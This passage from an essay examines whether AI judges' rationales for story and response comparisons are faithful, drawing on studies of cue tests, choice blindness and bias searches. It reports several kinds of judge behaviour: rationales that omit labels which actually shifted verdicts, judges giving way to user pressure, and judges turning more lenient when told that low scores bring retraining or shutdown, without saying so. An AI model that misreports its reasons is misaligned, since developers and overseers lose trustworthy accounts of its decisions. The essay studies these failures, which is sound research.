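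High ratings were reasonable overall, since between 74% and 97% of explanations, depending on which model wrote them, cited a reason that the rule system had actually applied. Arunkumar calls this property fidelity. But the ratings barely helped to identify the explanations that lacked it. Arunkumar measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen explanation with fidelity gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen one without it, counting a tie as half. The three raters scored between 0.54 and 0.56, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ratings would give 1.

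The raters also judged whether a request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts that the explanation named. The best rater reached an AUROC of 0.97 on this question, but another reached only 0.67. So a text-only rater can do well when it is asked the right question and the decision follows explicit rules, because the rules determine what would happen after a change. A reader comparing two short stories has no such rules for working out what R would do if their imagery were equal.

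The study is only indirect evidence about people who read a story judge's rationale. The raters were models, and Arunkumar asked them whether the reasons were correct rather than convincing. The models that wrote the explanations did not make the decisions they were explaining. But the rule systems allowed an exact check, so the ratings were clearly wrong.

### Whose plausibility?

Plausibility also depends on who reads the rationale. Q chose story B because it had the better plot. Suppose readers who care mostly about plot give Q's rationale 5 out of 5, and readers who care mostly about imagery give it 2. If seven out of ten readers care mostly about plot, the average is 4.1. If three do, it is 2.9. Q decided in the same way and wrote the same words in both cases, so the rationale's faithfulness hasn't changed.

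Real readers seem to divide in roughly this way. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) combined five datasets in which 101 people had evaluated 1,471 stories and synopses, some written by people and some by language models. They described each text with 17 features, such as average sentence length, coherence and changes in emotion, and estimated how much each feature mattered to each reader. Their basic model is the one behind judges P, Q and R, but a more flexible method that allows features to interact predicted readers' preferences better.

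The readers fell into two groups. One, mainly non-experts, gave most weight to readability and rich language. The other, mainly experts, cared more about how themes developed, how varied the rhetoric was and how feeling shifted through the story. Expertise may not fully explain the difference, because critics and lay readers appeared in different datasets and evaluated different texts on different scales. Marco and colleagues also studied preferences between texts and did not ask anyone to rate rationales. Still, a rationale that praised a story for being easy to read would probably not convince both groups equally.

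The average rating therefore depends on who the readers are as well as on the rationale. One remedy is to ask readers a more specific question, such as whether the rationale would convince someone who cares mainly about plot. Readers who prefer imagery could still answer fairly, much as someone who dislikes horror can recognize a good argument for a horror film.

An AI judge that knows its readers could tell one that story B won for its plot and another that it won for its dialogue. Both rationales might convince their readers and describe the story accurately, but the judge may have given no weight to dialogue. Under the justification view this need not be a fault, since a good advocate chooses arguments that suit the audience. Readers who compared what they were told would probably object, which suggests that they had taken the rationales as reports of how the judge decided.

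### Objections to pursuing plausibility

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that plausibility should not be a goal for AI explanations. They point out that someone who explains a decision may want to persuade, while the person who asks for the explanation usually wants to understand. A system that aims for plausibility therefore has a goal its readers don't share.

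Their main example is an imaginary program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative and highlights the words behind each decision. The program has learned to highlight the kinds of words that people highlight. One reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The program classifies the review as negative because it associates the word "Iran" with negative reviews, but it highlights "disappointed". A reader will think that the program made an understandable mistake, and will not discover that replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have reversed the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie.

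When neither story is the correct choice, the rationale cannot excuse a wrong answer, so part of this objection no longer applies. But the rationale still hides the real influence on the verdict. R's remark about imagery conceals its preference for length, just as "disappointed" conceals "Iran". Jacovi and Goldberg may go too far, though, in assuming that readers want only to understand the decision, since a reader who asks for reasons to prefer B and gets good ones has not been cheated.

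*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, May 2026), a position paper, takes a more moderate line. It concerns language models that predict and explain people's choices, such as which gamble someone will take. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, producing a rationale for it, and explaining it. Wang would credit a model with producing a rationale if experts find the rationale coherent and plausible, but with explaining the decision only if there is evidence that its account tracks what actually shaped the choice.

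Wang suggests comparing a model's account with one from a system that merely learns the outcome and invents reasons for it. To apply this to judges, a researcher could give another model the two stories, tell it that R picked A, and ask it for reasons. If readers find those reasons as convincing as R's own, the persuasiveness of R's rationale is no evidence that it is faithful.

### Presenting the text as an argument

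Defenders of the justification view can accept almost all of this. Wang allows that a rationale may count as an explanation for practical purposes if it helps someone to understand, contest or act on a decision. The simplest reply is to stop presenting the text as a report of how the judge decided. A judge could give its verdict and then, under a heading such as "The case for story A", list the considerations in A's favour. R would then make no claim about how it decided, so it could not misdescribe it.

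*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) proposes a similar change of name. It argues that a model's explanations of its answers are outputs like any other, and calls them "exoplanations". The title now looks too sweeping, since Atkinson and colleagues trained models whose reported preferences closely matched their choices. A different name would still be useful where nobody has checked whether the explanations are faithful.

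Jacovi and Goldberg also support part of this reply. They propose a system that first decides using the whole text, then selects a passage as evidence, and finally checks that it would make the same decision from the passage alone. The system openly presents the passage as support for a decision it has already made. For the three judges, the final check would be whether each would make the same choice if the stories differed only in the quality its rationale mentions. P would still choose A for its imagery, with a total of +6, and Q would still choose B for its plot, with a total of −4. R's total would be 0, so its rationale would fail the check. But this check requires access to the judge, so anyone who adopts it has given up evaluating rationales from their text alone.

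A defender who leaves out the check has to make sure readers understand that the rationale is only a justification. The story-judging prompt described earlier puts the comparison under the heading "Reasoning", just before the verdict, and most people would take it as an account of how the judge decided. A new heading may not prevent this, since Jacovi and Goldberg cite evidence that even experts trust the faithfulness of explanations too much. Developers who want to know what a judge will reward would also need another source, because they cannot learn what R prefers from an argument for A.

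If a rationale is only an argument, the judge also has no particular reason to be the one who writes it. Another model or a person could write it, and could argue for the losing story too. For the pair of stories that split readers four to three, the best case for each story would probably help both writers more than a case for the winner alone.

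## The doubt that there is a settled decision process to report

Anyone who treats a rationale as a report assumes that the judge had some way of deciding. A sceptic may doubt this, especially when neither story is better. The judge of the humble-god stories may have had no preference until it was prompted for one, and then formed one on the spot. The wording of the prompt, the order of the stories or a random draw could have tipped it towards B. If so, the sceptic argues, the remark about the fully drawn god cannot describe how the judge decided, accurately or inaccurately, because there was no settled process to describe. Readers could still assess whether the rationale is plausible, but not whether it is faithful.

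Judges may well lack lasting preferences between many pairs of stories, but something specific could still have led to the verdict they gave. The psychological research behind the sceptic's argument mostly suggests that something did.

### Preferences assembled on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Slovic borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks many preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, because people construct them while answering a question.

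Slovic's best-known evidence comes partly from a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between a safe bet, with an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a long shot, with a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79. They chose the two about equally often. But when asked to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, about 88% asked more for the long shot. Even among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% did so. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit such results, but the reversals persisted. Slovic wonders in what sense preferences exist if two ways of asking about them produce opposite rankings.

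Language models can be just as changeable. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) cites studies in which models' measured values and preferences shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions or the answer options. Some choices may be much less stable than others. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models gave the same answer when the order of two options changed. For most model families, the effect of order was greatest within one range of time horizons. A judge might similarly have firm preferences about some pairs of stories and none about others.

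However, the casino players weren't answering at random. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amount of money at stake, while choosing a bet depends more on the chances of winning. A player who said "I chose this bet because I'd probably win" may well have been right about why she chose it, even if she then put a higher price on the other bet.

Slovic also describes an experiment that resembles choosing between two stories when no choice is objectively correct. Participants adjusted pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and numbers of home runs, until they considered them equally good. When they later had to choose between them, they tended to pick the option that was better on the more important measure, such as the player with the higher batting average. Their choices followed a rule that they could have reported, even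 though they had judged the options equally good.

### Wrong reasons for real choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

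The shoppers' explanations may have been partly true. A shopper could have imagined that the last pair she handled was softer and chosen it for that reason. Her explanation would then be faithful but unsound, like the rationale of a judge that misreads a story. It would also be incomplete, because it would leave out how position influenced what she noticed.

In another study, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a passage about the messiness of the baby's crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read the passage predicted much the same effect.

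Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain themselves by asking what would plausibly have caused their response. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is also plausible. In another experiment, women read a job applicant's file in which the researchers varied five details, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Their reports of how these details had affected their rating of her intelligence correlated at 0.94 with the actual effects. The correlation was −0.31 for how much they liked her. People who had only heard the details summarized did about as well on both questions, so the women's accuracy about intelligence is no evidence that they had observed their own thinking.

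These findings warrant caution because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. And a factor can influence a choice without being its main cause, so people who named something else may have been right.

These studies don't support the claim that there is nothing to report. Nisbett and Wilson could say that readers were mistaken about the crib passage only because they had measured the passage's effect. Likewise, if swapping the order of two stories reverses a judge's verdict, then order influenced the verdict, and a rationale that mentions only imagery omits that influence. Such reversals are evidence that rationales are unfaithful, and a rationale can be unfaithful only if there was something for it to misreport.

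### Annotators who defend the response they rejected

The stockings study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not whether it decided any one person's choice, since some would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested individual explanations in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice the swap "choice blindness".

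*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether choice blindness also affects the people whose preferences developers use to train AI. Fifty annotators recruited online each chose the better response in 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Annotators detected the swap in 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four. When they missed a swap, their justifications matched those for their real choices in length and timing.

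One annotator chose a response that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the annotator defended it as specific and accurate.

A sceptic might conclude that annotators have no real reasons for their choices and invent some when asked. But Wu's analysis of what they wrote is less favourable to this view. Language models sorted the 200 justifications according to which response each one fitted, and Wu reports these results:

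| What the justification contained | Share of swap trials |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they had selected | 9% |
| Content that fitted the response they had actually selected | 34.5% |
| Content that fitted the response on the page | 21% |
| Praise too vague to fit either one in particular | 35.5% |

Annotators who didn't object to the swap were therefore more likely to give reasons that fitted their real choice than reasons that fitted the swapped response. This doesn't prove that those reasons produced the choice, but the annotators seem to have retained something of their original comparison.

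Some people who don't object may also have noticed the swap. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerized versions of the experiment with 64 participants in total. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked which trials were swapped. From the answers, they estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they had not reported. The estimate was much higher for colour photographs (115 of 138 unreported swaps) than for faces (20 of 68). Participants' pupils also widened on swapped trials, including ones they didn't report. Many said they had thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the mismatches were part of the experiment.

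Wu argues that whether the annotator noticed makes no difference to developers, who receive the same wrong label either way. But it matters to the sceptic's argument, because someone who knowingly plays along has not forgotten what they chose.

### AI judges who are told they chose the other response

Wu also tested 15 language models as judges on 200 pairs of responses. Each judge picked a response and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly referred to the other response as the judge's choice and asked the judge to elaborate. Nine of the judges accepted this false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

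In another version, the judges gave only a letter as their first answer, with no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false attribution 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu suggests that some judges had been detecting the false attribution by comparing it with their own earlier text, and that a single letter gave them too little to compare. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 judges and fell in one, while six almost never accepted the false attribution in either version. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current judges.

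Some judges that accepted a false attribution may also have been going along with the user, as some of the human participants did. When a message correctly named the judge's choice but urged it to reconsider, the judges usually gave way, at a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 judges for which Wu had clean data. Wu treats giving in to pressure as a separate problem because many of these judges had firmly corrected a user who calmly misreported their choice, but this does not rule out agreeableness in the judges that accepted the false attribution.

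Wu reports that judges were more likely to accept a false attribution when their original preference was weak, but counted a preference as weak whenever the judge had picked the response that human annotators rejected. A judge can assign a high probability to a response that annotators rejected, so this finding is not good evidence that close calls are the easiest to reverse. A better test would use the probability that the judge gave to each response before it answered. The human evidence is more direct, since participants in Grassi and colleagues' study were less likely to report a swap when they had been less confident in their choice.

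Even a judge that accepts every false attribution may have explained its original verdict faithfully. Suppose judge P picks story A because it has the better imagery, and gives that as its reason. A user then tells P that it preferred B and asks why, and P answers that B has the better plot. This answer is false as an account of P's choice, because P never chose B. P has failed to keep track of its past choice, but its first rationale is still faithful.

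Resisting a false attribution is equally poor evidence of faithfulness. Judge R, which picked A for its length, might reread its own words, correct the user about which one it picked, and repeat that it chose A for its imagery. R would then have reported its choice correctly while giving the wrong reason both times.

### When chance decides

The sceptic has a stronger case when a random draw settles the answer. Language models usually produce a probability for each possible next word, and software then selects one, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice of its own. When Shkolnikov later asked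 which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

The models could stick to a secret choice if they had one. When Shkolnikov stated the choice in the text, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov added a randomly drawn option to the conversation, the models stuck to it about 99% of the time, and their explanations followed it too. A judge that states its verdict first could similarly give reasons for whichever story a random draw selected.

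But a judge comparing two stories differs from a model choosing among arbitrary options, because the stories affect the probabilities. Consider judge T, with weights of 1 for imagery, 2 for plot and 0 for length. It compares the same pair as P, Q and R, in which A is 2 points better on imagery and 1 point worse on plot. Its total is 2 − 2 = 0. Suppose T picks A with probability σ(total), using the function from the Bradley–Terry model:

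| Pair | T's total | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0 | 50% |
| Imagery made equal | −2 | 12% |
| Plot made equal | +2 | 88% |

If the draw selects A and T writes that A has the better imagery, T has named something that did count in A's favour, since without the better imagery A's chance would have been only 12%. T would be wrong to add that imagery decided the verdict, because B's plot counted just as heavily against A. The most faithful rationale would be roughly "A has the better imagery and B has the better plot, and I could hardly separate them." The closeness of the call is a fact about how the judge decided, so a rationale can report it, and a tester with access to T's probabilities could check it. A confident argument for A might be more convincing, but it would misrepresent how close the decision was.

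A judge can acquire a consistent tendency even from labels that contain no preference. In a third experiment, Wu trained reward models, which give each response a score, after swapping some of the human labels in their training data. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. When half of the labels were swapped at random, they carried no information about which response people preferred. The smaller model trained on them predicted human preferences no better than chance, but it still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39. This tendency is not a considered view of quality, but someone could still describe it accurately or inaccurately.

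### One verdict and a pattern of verdicts

The sceptic's argument is stronger against claims about a judge's lasting standards, such as "I value imagery above plot", than against explanations of a single verdict, such as "I picked A for its imagery". A judge can describe its general pattern correctly but be wrong about why it reached a particular verdict, or the reverse.

Suppose a judge uses P's weights half the time and Q's the other half, depending on small differences in the prompt. On one occasion it picks A and credits the imagery, and on another it picks B and credits the plot. Both rationales are faithful, but it would be false for the judge to add that it always puts imagery first.

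Some real models behave rather like this. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven models which joke was funnier in every possible pair from a set of 50. They also asked about moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. A model that has one ranking of the jokes but makes random errors, and usually prefers joke A to B and B to C, should prefer A to C at least as reliably. The models broke this rule too often for random error to explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed the same.

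A mixture of consistent rankings can produce this pattern. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: A, B, C; then B, C, A; then C, A, B. It will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Each answer follows from at least one of these rankings, but no single ranking fits all three. Chawla and colleagues found signs of more than one ranking of the jokes in five of the seven models, though the estimates for two of those five were unreliable. They say only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, not that they found those rankings inside the models. Several models also seemed to have more than one ranking of half-lives, so this kind of inconsistency can also occur when questions have a correct answer.

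Stable revealed weights, like those Cao and colleagues found, would not rule out such a mixture. If a judge alternated between P's weights and Q's, the weights fitted to each half of its verdicts would still be similar. They would fall between P's and Q's, and might describe none of its individual verdicts.

Inconsistent choices can still reflect a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) discuss human annotators who choose response A over B in 75% of contexts. They regard this as a weak but measurable preference, provided the choices vary because annotators give more weight to different legitimate considerations. They distinguish it from answers with no preference behind them and from answers that follow the wording or order of the options. An AI judge with a similar record could truthfully write that it leans towards A, and it could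 still explain its choice when it picks B.

The two kinds of claim therefore need different tests. The removal test suits an explanation of one verdict, as long as the tester keeps the prompt and story order fixed. To check a claim about the judge's general standards, the tester should use many pairs, reword the prompt and show the stories in both orders. Each question should go in a fresh conversation, because a judge that can see its previous verdict may look more consistent than it is. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own, but not when the researchers attributed it to another model.

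Which claim matters more depends on who is using the rationale. The writer of a losing story wants to know what counted against it on that occasion, while a developer who uses the judge's verdicts as rewards needs to know the pattern across verdicts. If the judge alternates between P's weights and Q's, the developer could read a few faithful rationales about imagery and still be badly wrong about what the judge will reward.

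## Whether judges mention what changed their verdicts

Editing a story to test a judge usually changes more than one thing at once. A cue test avoids this by leaving the stories unchanged. The tester adds a label to each of two stories, such as a date or a description of its author, and asks the judge for a verdict and a rationale. The tester then swaps the labels and asks again. If the verdict changes, the labels must be responsible, provided that the judge would give the same verdict whenever it saw the same prompt. The tester can then check whether the rationale mentions the labels.

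Suppose the judge of the humble-god stories picks B when the labels date A to 1950 and B to 2025, but picks A when the dates are swapped. Each time, it praises the characters in the story it picked. The dates decided the verdict but the judge didn't mention them, and this is true whichever story is better. The cue test, like the removal test, therefore works on creative writing as well as on factual answers. It also works on summaries, for which *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) swapped labels under three judging protocols.

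### Dates on stories and on factual answers

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues (2026) ran cue tests on six language models. They used 100 pairs of stories from LitBench and 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of factual questions that Reddit users wanted explained simply. After each pair, they added a sentence labelling each text, such as "Story 2 was written recently (in 2025)". Other labels described the text's source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown) or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The judge chose a text and then briefly explained why.

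They report two measures. They describe the verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places, but the figures in their tables measure something slightly different:

shift = (% of pairs where the judge picks the first text when it has the newer date) − (% where it picks the first text when it has the older date)

Each verdict that follows the newer date raises the shift, and each verdict that follows the older date lowers it. If 40 of 100 verdicts follow the newer date and 9 follow the older one, the shift is 31%, although 49 verdicts changed. Random changes tend to cancel out, so the shift is a good measure of a preference for newer texts, but it can understate how many verdicts changed. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that refer to the label.

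These are the results for dates:

| Judge | Shift, factual answers | Acknowledgment, factual answers | Shift, stories | Acknowledgment, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 46% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 57% | 29% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Llama3-70B | 37% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

When comparing stories, Claude 3 Haiku followed the newer date in at least 71 of its 100 verdicts but never mentioned a date. Gemma often mentioned dates when comparing factual answers, but never when comparing stories.

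A rate of zero means that none of the rationales for the changed verdicts mentioned the date. Gemma's 46% is harder to interpret because it covers all of Gemma's rationales, and the ones that mentioned the date may mostly be for verdicts that the date did not change.

### Are judges more biased about stories?

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that subjective tasks amplify these biases. Their results for source labels fit this claim, since all six judges shifted more towards human authors on stories than on factual answers. Gemma's shift was 21% on factual answers and 45% on stories, and Qwen's was 7% and 25%. But five of the six judges shifted less on stories when the labels were dates. For age and education, four of the six shifted more on stories. Gender and ethnicity had little effect on either kind of text.

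Across all the labels, the shifts in the tables average about 19% in size for stories and 15% for factual answers. (The paper gives 23% and 18%.) Claude 3 Haiku alone accounts for about half of the gap between stories and factual answers in the tables. Many of the individual differences, such as Qwen's 32% and 29% for dates, are small enough to be chance because each figure is based on only 100 pairs.

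The tables better support the claim that judges mention labels less often when comparing stories. With education labels, Qwen's acknowledgment rate fell from 76% on factual answers to 13% on stories, and Gemma's fell from 58% to 6.5%. The other four judges rarely mentioned education in either setting.

Even if judges do shift more on stories, they may not care more about the labels. Suppose that judges P, Q and R from the earlier example each add 3 points to whichever story has the newer date:

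| Judge | Total without dates | Total if A is newer | Total if B is newer | Does the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | +5 | +8 (picks A) | +2 (picks A) | No |
| Q | −2 | +1 (picks A) | −5 (picks B) | Yes |
| R | +2 | +5 (picks A) | −1 (picks B) | Yes |

All three judges give the date the same weight, but it changes only the verdicts of Q and R, whose totals were closer to zero. If judges find pairs of stories harder to separate than pairs of factual answers, the same bias will change more verdicts on stories. A change in P's confidence would reveal the label's effect even on P, as with judge S.

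### Biased but faithful

Marioriyad and colleagues expect a faithful judge to base its verdicts only on the quality of the texts, ignore irrelevant labels, and report what drove its decisions. The first two requirements concern verdicts, and the third concerns rationales. A judge that picks story B and writes "I chose it because it is newer" is biased, because the date influenced its verdict, but faithful, because it described its decision accurately.

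The distinction is especially useful when no verdict is correct, because people may disagree about whether a judge should ignore a label. Haverals and Martin note in *The human-authorship halo* (2025) that literary theorists disagree about whether authorship should affect how people interpret a text. One reader might admire a story more after learning it dates from 1950, because its ideas were unusual then, while another might think only the words on the page count. Both can agree that a judge misleads its readers if it picks a story for its date but gives the characters as its only reason.

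In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) call any systematic effect of a feature on a model's decisions a bias, and leave open whether the effect is inappropriate.

A biased judge is also easier to correct when its rationales are faithful. A developer who reads that the judge prefers newer stories can hide the dates or decide the preference is acceptable. If the rationales cite the characters instead, the developer has no reason to do either.

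A judge can also claim an influence that did not exist. On factual answers, Gemma mentioned the authors' ethnicity in 25% of its rationales and Qwen in 46%, but their shifts were 0% and −3%. If they cited ethnicity as a reason for their choices, many of those rationales were probably unfaithful. But they may only have repeated the label, and a shift of zero can also occur when verdicts change in opposite directions and cancel out.

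For this reason, Arcuschin and colleagues count a feature as mentioned only when the model cites it in justifying its decision, but they count remarks that the feature was "not a factor" as citations. Such a remark shows that the model detected the feature, but it is false if the feature changed the decision. A tester interested in faithfulness should count a false remark against the judge.

### When a rationale leaves the label out

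A judge that doesn't mention a label may have given an incomplete rationale rather than a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this objection to cue tests of models that reason in words before answering. The objection also applies to the story judges, because Marioriyad and colleagues asked them for only a brief reason.

When A has the newer date, judges Q and R both pick A. Suppose both write "A has the better imagery". Imagery gives A 2 points in Q's total. Without them the total would be −1 and Q would pick B, so Q's verdict did depend on imagery, but it also depended on the date, which Q omitted. R gives imagery no weight, so its rationale is false. The cue test gives the same result for both judges. To tell them apart, the tester would also have to make the imagery equal, as in the removal test.

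Zaman and Srivastava tested whether models omit influences simply because explanations are selective. They gave three small models questions with a hint, such as a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, the model failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. They then generated 128 explanations for each question. For one model, the chance that at least one explanation in a set of 16 would mention the professor was close to 90%, but it stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra explanations made little difference when the hint was in the prompt's formatting or metadata.

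In these results, the same model sometimes mentions the hint and sometimes doesn't, which suggests that some omissions are a matter of selection. But readers usually see only one rationale. If a different date would have reversed the verdict, a rationale that omits the date may contain only true statements, but it still gives the reader a poor idea of how the judge decided.

### Newer tests

Newer models have superseded all six judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, so its figures are a poor guide to current judges. Several other studies cover somewhat later models, but not the strongest ones of late 2026.

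Haverals and Martin ran the test closest to choosing between two stories. They took 30 exercises from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 styles, paired each with a version by GPT-4, and asked which text better matched the intended style. Thirteen AI judges picked GPT-4's version 29.8% of the time when the labels were correct and 64.1% of the time when the labels attributed it to a human. The 556 human participants shifted less, from 47.8% to 61.5%.

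In a second study, 14 models each judged texts by all 14 models against Queneau's. In 5,846 cases, a judge explained its choice between the same two texts under both correct and reversed labels, and it picked a different text in 32.5% of them. Haverals and Martin used language models to identify the criteria in each rationale and which text each criterion favoured. At least one criterion switched from favouring one text to favouring the other in 96% of the cases where the verdict changed, compared with about 1% of the cases where it stayed the same.

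One of the exercises in the English translation of Queneau is in Cockney dialect. When the labels were correct, judges praised its heavy phonetic spelling as a sign of authenticity. When the labels attributed this version to an AI, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible".

The label may have changed how the judges read the dialect, much as a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study might have imagined that the last pair of stockings was softer. The complaint about spelling would then be faithful but incomplete. Or the judges may have chosen the text with the human label and then looked for reasons to praise it. The study can't show which happened. The judges gave their reasons after choosing, and Haverals and Martin warn against treating those reasons as showing how the judges decided, and do not report how often the judges mentioned the labels. Either way, someone who read that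 a judge admires phonetic spelling would be wrong to expect it to reward phonetic spelling next time.

Some rationales were plainly unsound. In one exercise that bans the letter "e", GPT-4o Mini picked GPT-4's version and praised it for omitting the letter, although "e" appears in it nine times.

### Judges who know what their scores will lead to

A tester can put the cue in the judge's instructions instead of attaching it to a text. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, asked three AI judges to classify 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In some versions of the prompt, they added that models with low scores would be retrained or shut down, or that models with high scores would be released to millions of users.

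The judges tended to become more lenient, even in the version about millions of users, which the researchers had expected to make them stricter. In the largest shift on the two safety datasets, a version of DeepSeek-R1 went from calling 33.1% of borderline responses unsafe to calling 23.3% unsafe. On the other dataset, the same warning made this judge slightly stricter about borderline responses. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two datasets, but the shifts in their detailed results average only about 0.3 to 2.6 points.

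They also searched the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before its verdicts for signs that it had considered these consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. As evidence of unmentioned influence, this is limited because they checked only one of the three judges and relied on a list of words and phrases, including "consequence", "permanently" and "production". It would be surprising if a model never used any of these words while discussing thousands of responses, many of them about dangerous activities, so the search may not have worked as intended. The result should be repeated with a different method before readers rely on it.

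### Influences that nobody planted

A cue test detects only the influence that the tester plants. If R ignores dates, it will pass a test with date labels while still picking longer stories and citing their imagery as the reason. Length matters more to a developer than dates do, because a model in training can make its stories longer but usually can't attach a date to them.

Arcuschin and colleagues address this problem by searching for influences instead of choosing one in advance. A language model reads a sample of inputs and suggests features that might affect the decision. It then edits each input to make versions with and without each feature. The researchers flag a feature if it shifts decisions in one direction more often than expected by chance and the model being tested cites it in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

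One study tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed between versions, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

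This study also suggests that models often mention what influences them. Across the three tasks, the model had cited the feature in 83% of the combinations of model and feature that the researchers did not flag. The unmentioned effects in the hiring task were fairly small, between 2.7 and 5.1 percentage points.

Testers could use a similar search to look for influences that story judges don't mention, such as a story's length or happy ending. But they would again have to edit the stories, a difficulty that cue tests avoid. The search can also miss features that the language model doesn't suggest.

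Each of these tests needs a comparison with changes that should not matter. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested how often judges changed their verdicts when researchers altered only surface features such as punctuation and informal wording. A Llama judge changed about 12% of its verdicts when the wording was made more colloquial, while a GPT judge changed only about 2% under any single kind of alteration. Newer or larger judges tended to change fewer verdicts. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after a trivial edit and also 12% after a label swap, the test gives no evidence that the label affects its verdicts.

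### Do a judge's scores explain its verdict?

Some judges fill in a form, scoring the texts on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. Researchers can then check, without planting anything, whether the verdicts follow from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. Their judges compared pairs of responses to a benchmark of 500 difficult requests on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall, using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

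For each comparison *i*, the researchers tried to predict the overall grade *o* from the five criterion grades *f*:

*o*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*f*ᵢ₁ + β₂*f*ᵢ₂ + … + β₅*f*ᵢ₅ + error

The β values are weights chosen to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The researchers also fitted a version that lets the criteria interact. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in overall grades that the criterion grades account for, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

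GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, at 0.74. DeepSeek-R1-32B had 0.29 when it reasoned before answering and as low as 0.10 when it did not. In that last case, a reader would have learned very little from its five grades about why it preferred one response overall.

R² can be low even when a judge's verdicts follow from its grades. One possible reason is that the instructions told judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each request, while the formula uses one set of weights for all requests. Suppose a judge considers only correctness for mathematics questions and only style for stories. If half of the requests are of each kind, and the judge's grades for correctness and style are unrelated and equally varied, R² will be 0.5, although every verdict follows exactly from a grade on the form.

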